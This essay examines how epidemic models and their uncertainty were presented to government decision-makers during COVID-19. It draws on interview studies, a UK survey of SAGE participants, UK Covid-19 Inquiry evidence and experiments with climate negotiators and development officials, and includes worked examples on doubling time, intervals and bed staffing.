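Few officials can take part in experiments, so researchers have mostly asked them, or the modellers who advised them, what worked. *Visual preferences for communicating modelling* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 27 people in 12 countries and Hong Kong about the charts governments saw during COVID-19. The UK's public inquiry took evidence from advisers. A few experiments have recruited officials, but none of these tested epidemic charts.

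### Interviews in 13 places

The interviews took place between April 2023 and May 2024 and lasted about an hour each. Hadley and colleagues chose places in every region of the world and at every income level, but left out countries where modelling had not informed national decisions. They asked each interviewee for an example of a chart that had worked well and one that people had misunderstood.

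Fifteen of the 27 interviewees were academic modellers and three were independent scientific advisers. Only nine worked in government, four of them in senior posts such as head of a health ministry or chief scientific adviser. In three countries, all the interviewees were modellers. Much of the study's evidence on what policymakers liked therefore comes from modellers recalling policymakers' reactions two or three years later.

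Nearly everyone interviewed asked for simple charts without prompting. Most modelling teams used a line over time, with past data on the left and projections on the right. Opinions differed on more elaborate graphics. Interactive charts were popular in Kenya early in the pandemic, and the president's office in Uganda used animations and short videos, but advisers in South Korea thought modellers overdid maps and dashboards. "Simple" could mean, for example, showing fewer lines, more familiar quantities or less uncertainty. Of these, only showing less uncertainty removes information that a decision may depend on.

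Modellers from six countries, including France, Japan and Colombia, said in interviews that they presented options by drawing the same curve several times, changing one assumption each time. Policymakers used the results to plan beds and other resources. To make the comparison fair, teams used the same vertical axis on every graph or put all the options on one graph.

Policymakers also liked horizontal lines marking a threshold, most often the number of intensive-care beds. When Australian modellers forecast a later Omicron wave, they drew a line at the intensive-care occupancy of the first and added a table with the probability of exceeding it. Officials had already experienced that level of demand, so they could judge what exceeding it would mean without relying on an estimate of capacity.

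Teams in Canada and the UK greyed out recent data that were still incomplete. The study reports this practice but does not test whether it kept anyone from mistaking the incomplete data for a real decline.

Canadian policymakers at first struggled to accept curves that ran off the top of the graph, and some commentators thought these curves damaged the modellers' credibility. Confidence grew as data came in. In March 2021 Canada's public health agency published a long-range forecast of the Alpha variant's effect, and in April it showed the same chart with the new data drawn over it, which gave officials an unusually direct way to judge how far to trust the next forecast.

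### Doubling time or R

Interviewees in Uganda and the UK found that policymakers understood doubling time more easily than R. People can understand doubling time without any extra facts, but to use R they have to remember that 1 is the dividing line between growth and decline.

On 22 July 2020, Patrick Vallance, the UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote in his private notes that the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published the note in its November 2025 report. Doubling times can still be easier than R for most people, even if some struggle with them.

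The interviewees also recommended a more practical measure, the time until some event. Suppose COVID-19 patients occupy 400 of a region's 1,000 beds and their number doubles every ten days. The beds will be full in

$$10 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1000}{400}\right) \approx 13 \text{ days}$$

if growth continues at that rate. A minister can act on "full in about 13 days" without understanding exponential growth. The figure needs a range as well, because a doubling time of 7 days would give 9 days and one of 14 days would give 19.

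### Wide intervals

Decision-makers in Hong Kong and mainland China said that wide confidence intervals confused them, and they often asked for estimates they could act on. New Zealand advisers had a name for charts with intervals so wide that they could have been drawn with a crayon. Another interviewee said intervals mattered in academic work but not in policy. Advisers who passed results between modellers and ministers in the UK and South Africa were less dismissive, and described a "difficult dance" between keeping the message short and making sure people understood its limits.

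These complaints are good evidence that officials found such charts unhelpful, but not that the intervals were too wide. The early estimates of R for Wuhan needed wide intervals, and narrower ones would have been easier to use but misleading. The decision-makers in Hong Kong who objected asked the modellers to explain what the estimates meant for policy. A modeller can do that without narrowing the interval, for example by saying whether hospitals would fill by March at every value in it or only at those in the upper half.

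Hadley and colleagues, who coined the term "re-translation", report that several interviewees judged an explanation partly by whether the adviser who heard it could repeat it correctly to someone else. If an interval confuses the adviser, it is unlikely to reach the people they brief.

### The dispute over central estimates

Everyone in the study agreed that uncertainty was the hardest thing to convey. Many teams stopped drawing a median because people fixated on its exact values. One interviewee recalled, "We refused to show anyone a median!" The South Korean modellers moved in the opposite direction.

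| Team | What it showed | What the interviewees reported |
|---|---|---|
| A French team | Lower and higher estimates, with no central one highlighted | It drew attention to the range |
| New Zealand | 10 to 15 individual runs from within a band | It conveyed that outcomes could vary |
| Australia | A sample of runs, in regular use | Officials learned to notice when the runs spread out |
| South Korea, Delta wave | Several estimates | The government could not tell whether cases were rising or falling |
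| South Korea, Omicron wave | Best-estimate curves | The modellers changed format because of the earlier confusion |

South Korean officials wanted to know whether the epidemic was going up or down. Readers can't tell this from a chart where some curves rise and others fall, and they have to guess how likely each direction is. With a single curve, they can see a direction but not the chance that it is wrong.

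Suppose hospitals admit 200 patients a day and the estimated growth rate is 0.015 a day, with a 95% interval of −0.02 to 0.05. The best estimate for four weeks later is about 300 admissions a day, with an interval of about 110 to 810. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is a 20% chance that admissions are already falling. A modeller could tell the government, "Admissions are probably rising, with a probability of 80%." This is as direct an answer as a single curve gives, and people planning beds can then see the estimate of 300 with its range.

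The French and New Zealand teams had a different problem. Their readers treated a central estimate as certain, which matters most when the question is how large a wave will be. The formats that solved this problem also have drawbacks. New Zealand's model runs came from within a band, so officials would not have seen any epidemic more severe than the band's upper edge.

Nobody measured whether either change improved understanding or decisions. The South Korean comparison also spans two waves, and officials had more experience reading projections by the second. It is still a reason to doubt a general rule that policymakers should never see a central estimate.

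### British modellers and advisers in early 2021

McCabe and Donnelly (2021), in *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, asked similar questions in Britain during the pandemic. They invited 174 people to complete a survey, nearly all of whom had attended SAGE, its modelling committee or Scotland's advisory group, and 46 replied. They also interviewed 11 advisers, former advisers and specialists in science communication, none of whom was a minister.

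About 82% of survey respondents called the range of scenarios at least reasonably broad, and 85% said discussions with decision-makers had informed the scenarios at least sometimes. These discussions often went through the modelling committee's secretariat, and many respondents thought information flowed more readily from modellers to government than the other way.

The handling of uncertainty was a common complaint. One respondent thought decision-makers were often "too focused on a single scenario". John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, and John Krebs, a former chairman of the Food Standards Agency, both wanted modellers to communicate uncertainty better. But another respondent said that communication with policymakers "hasn't really been a problem", and that the public had been slightly harder to reach.

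Few of the respondents were in a good position to know what ministers understood. About 41% described their involvement in policy decisions as minimal. Three-quarters of those invited did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger views or better experiences than the rest.

The date of the survey also matters because it ran from January to March 2021, after the leader of the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce had begun attending the modellers' meetings. John Edmunds told McCabe and Donnelly that modellers had tried to cover the main policy options, but he later told the public inquiry that they had spent too little time on lockdown in early March 2020. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the survey would miss the period when modellers and policymakers worked together least well.

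### What the UK inquiry found about ministers

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard evidence that ministers and officials without scientific training often struggled to understand or question scientific advice. Helen MacNamara, then Deputy Cabinet Secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. Vallance said he often had to explain the same concept many times. He described Johnson as hard work in this respect, though not necessarily unique among leaders.

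Vallance wrote in his notes on 11 June 2020 that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". The distinction is basic to advice about a new variant. If a variant raises deaths from 10 to 13 per 1,000 infected people, the relative increase is 30% and the absolute increase is three in 1,000. A listener who confuses the two could think that 300 more of those 1,000 people would die.

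Vallance told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he wrote his notes late in the evening to clear his head, never meant anyone to read them, and sometimes disagreed with an entry two days later. That makes them poor evidence of anyone's settled ability. It also means that he was not writing to defend himself, whereas most people who give statements to an inquiry are.

Johnson said in his own evidence that Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, had presented the science in the way most useful to politicians. This does not contradict the notes, because a listener can sincerely admire an explanation and still misunderstand it.

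The inquiry's criticism of how ministers understood modelling was mostly that they "failed to grasp" the difference between a forecast and a scenario, and often treated scenarios as forecasts. Whitty recalled that the scenarios were neither meant nor presented as predictions, but that people often took them that way. His account is too generous to the modellers in at least one case, because Report 9 used the phrase "we would predict".

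The inquiry's example is the government's public use of the October 2020 winter scenarios. This is weak evidence about what ministers understood. The slide itself called the curves scenarios, and the later criticism that the "predictions" had failed came from the press and some politicians. The government could also have misused the scenarios in public while understanding what they were.

The inquiry's report also defines a reasonable worst case as the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, although the one prepared for that winter included restrictions. The inquiry had years to prepare and expert witnesses to consult, and it was still unclear about the assumptions behind a scenario, so ministers reading a briefing overnight probably were too.

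Modellers tried to explain their work. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling committee, gave technical briefings to journalists and often answered questions at Taskforce meetings from January 2021. Two committee members joined the Taskforce part-time, and the committee wrote explanatory papers. The inquiry found that gaps in understanding still persisted throughout the pandemic. Matthew Keeling, a modeller at Warwick, told the inquiry that politicians asked questions no model could answer, and that modellers often struggled to explain the subtleties and uncertainties.

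Similar problems arose elsewhere in the UK:

- In Scotland, Andrew Morris, who chaired the government's advisory group, said that stressing uncertainty went against the normal style of advice, in which government often prefers "a single best prediction".
- In Wales, Brendan Collins, who chaired the modelling subgroups, thought expectations of modelling had sometimes been too high.
- In Northern Ireland, the health department's chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, said that ministers at times looked for certainty. The inquiry found no evidence that politicians there had asked to see the scientific papers behind the advice.

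Advisers rarely learned what had happened to their work. Whitty and Vallance did not report ministers' discussions back to SAGE, which protected the committee from political pressure. But James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science group, said that advice often seemed to disappear into a "black hole". Modellers cannot correct a minister's misreading of a chart, or improve the next one, if they never hear how the minister interpreted it.

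### Training and other remedies

The inquiry recommended a short training module on core scientific and modelling concepts. Governments would prepare it in advance and give it to decision-makers, officials and communications staff at the start of an emergency. The inquiry also recommended that advisers receive feedback and offer ministers a range of options.

The proposed timing is doubtful because ministers have the least time to learn in the first weeks of an emergency. In February 2020 alone, the epidemic could have doubled several times while they learned. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, told McCabe and Donnelly that scientific knowledge has to improve before a crisis because a government that starts during one will always be behind. Regular exercises with real charts would also resemble what helped in Australia, where officials got better at reading model runs by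 using them repeatedly.

Ministers depend on officials, so officials' training matters too. Vallance testified that a review he helped to lead before the pandemic found that only 10% of entrants to the civil service's graduate scheme for future leaders had a degree in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine. The government then set a target of 50% by 2024. Having more scientists would make it easier for departments to question advice, but a degree in a subject such as chemistry does not teach the difference between a projection and a forecast.

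In its response of March 2026, the UK Government made several promises about scientific advice:

| Subject | Promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at SAGE | Invite the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland from the start of an emergency | They attend as observers unless the chair gives them a fuller role |
| Choice of experts | Refresh the selection process during 2026 | It will only explore open calls for applicants |
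| Publication | Publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable | The government of the day may withhold advice that could cause harm |
| Support for advisers | Update their terms by 2027, with guidance on compensating universities | The response does not guarantee payment |

It also plans a central taskforce to coordinate data and analysis in a long emergency, and accepts that decision-makers need a range of options. In an earlier response in January 2025, it proposed two-way feedback between experts and lead officials. This could help with the "black hole" if officials tell experts what ministers misunderstood.

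None of the promises in the table concerns how advisers state their confidence or how well ministers understand it. The government's response concentrates on the inquiry's 19 formal recommendations, which do not include the training module. The government passed the report's other findings to its policy teams for consideration, without committing anyone to attend a course.

### Experiments with climate negotiators and development officials

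Valentina Bosetti and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment at the 2015 Paris climate conference with 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators. They asked the participants how likely various amounts of global warming were by 2100, showed each a summary of climate models' forecasts in one of three formats, and then asked again. The formats were similar to those in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

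The policymakers changed their answers cautiously, giving the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They changed their answers more when the chart showed each model's estimate as well as the statistical range. More than 140 European business students did the same task. They started from similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did, and the chart format made no difference to them. If the researchers had tested only students, they would have concluded that the choice of chart did not matter.

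This is direct evidence that results from the public or from students may not apply to officials. It also gives some support to showing separate models or runs beside an interval. But negotiators had spent years forming views about warming, whereas few ministers had any opinion about a new coronavirus in January 2020. Resistance to new forecasts might have been a bigger problem later in the pandemic, after ministers had seen several projections turn out wrong. Giving a forecast limited weight can also be reasonable, since American case forecasts performed poorly during the largest waves.

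Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied whether people pay attention to the width of a confidence interval. Their participants included government officials, development practitioners and researchers, many of them at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants gave their beliefs about the effects of development programmes before and after seeing results from studies. They gave too little weight to the width of the confidence intervals, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect, and responded more to good news than to bad.

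An epidemic example shows why this matters. Suppose a minister expects a peak of 1,000 hospital admissions a day, with a standard deviation of 200, and a new model projects 1,600. If both uncertainties follow bell curves and the two sources are independent, the minister should give the model a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{minister}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{minister}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{model}}^2}$$

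| 95% interval from the model | Weight on the model | Minister's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to 2,000 | 50% | 1,300 |
| 400 to 2,800 | 10% | 1,060 |

A minister who ignores the width of an interval will reach about the same number whether it is wide or narrow. A test of reading accuracy would not detect this error, because the minister may still read out both ends of the interval correctly.

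Officials sometimes care about the strength of evidence. In an experiment by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, Brazilian municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies and valued larger studies more. A sample size may be easier to interpret than an interval, because most people know that a bigger study is better. For a forecast, the nearest equivalent might be a note on how much data it is based on.

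The Brazilian study and Vivalt and Coville's both concerned programmes such as schooling and local taxes, where an official can wait for another study, rather than an outbreak that doubles in a week. The tendency to overlook an interval's width probably carries over to epidemics, because time pressure gives people less chance to think about it. The preference for good news could be more harmful in an epidemic, since a minister who gives extra weight to the most hopeful model may delay restrictions.

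### Whether policymakers want only one number

Modellers often complain that policymakers want a single number, and the evidence partly supports them. Morris described that preference in Scotland, decision-makers in Hong Kong asked for actionable estimates, and South Korean officials wanted one direction. But the same interview study also found strong demand for options and thresholds, which a single number can't provide. Some officials may ask for a single number because they have to decide how much of something to order.

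Suppose a region has 1,000 beds and is considering whether to tighten its rules. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, a model might give these results:

| | Keep the current rules | Tighten the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of peak demand | 1,100 beds | 690 beds |
| 95% interval | 600 to 2,000 | 400 to 1,200 |
| Chance of needing more than 1,000 beds | 62% | 10% |
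| Number of beds to staff | 1,620 | 990 |

The last row assumes that being one bed short costs nine times as much as staffing one bed that stays empty. The best number of beds is then the percentile of demand given by

$$q = \frac{\text{cost of a missing bed}}{\text{cost of a missing bed} + \text{cost of an empty bed}} = \frac{9}{9+1} = 90\%$$

A health minister who asks how many beds to staff needs one number for each option, but not the central estimate, because staffing for that under the current rules would leave the region short half the time. To calculate the right number, the modeller needs the full range of demand, and the policymaker has to say how bad a shortage would be compared with staffing beds that go unused.

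If policymakers are given only a range, they can each pick the end that supports their view. A minister who opposes restrictions can point to 600 beds, and a colleague who favours them can point to 2,000. A table that gives the chance of running out of beds under each policy is harder to misuse, because both ministers have to explain how much risk they are willing to accept.

Giving policymakers a list of options also doesn't guarantee that they will choose what advisers prefer. On 21 September 2020 SAGE gave the government five possible measures, including a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government did not adopt the package at that time. Ministers may have understood the advice but decided against it because they also had to consider jobs, schools and public support. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett nevertheless concludes that a short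 lockdown that month might have made the November one shorter or even unnecessary.

Advisers and politicians both have reasons to remember such episodes in their own favour, because advisers bear less of the blame for a late decision if ministers misunderstood the science, and ministers bear less if the advice was unclear. The inquiry also found, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that Vallance and other scientists had been wrong to advise against early lockdowns. The written advice and the minutes can show what ministers received, but not what they understood. Finding that out would have required asking them at the time to explain the chart in their own words.
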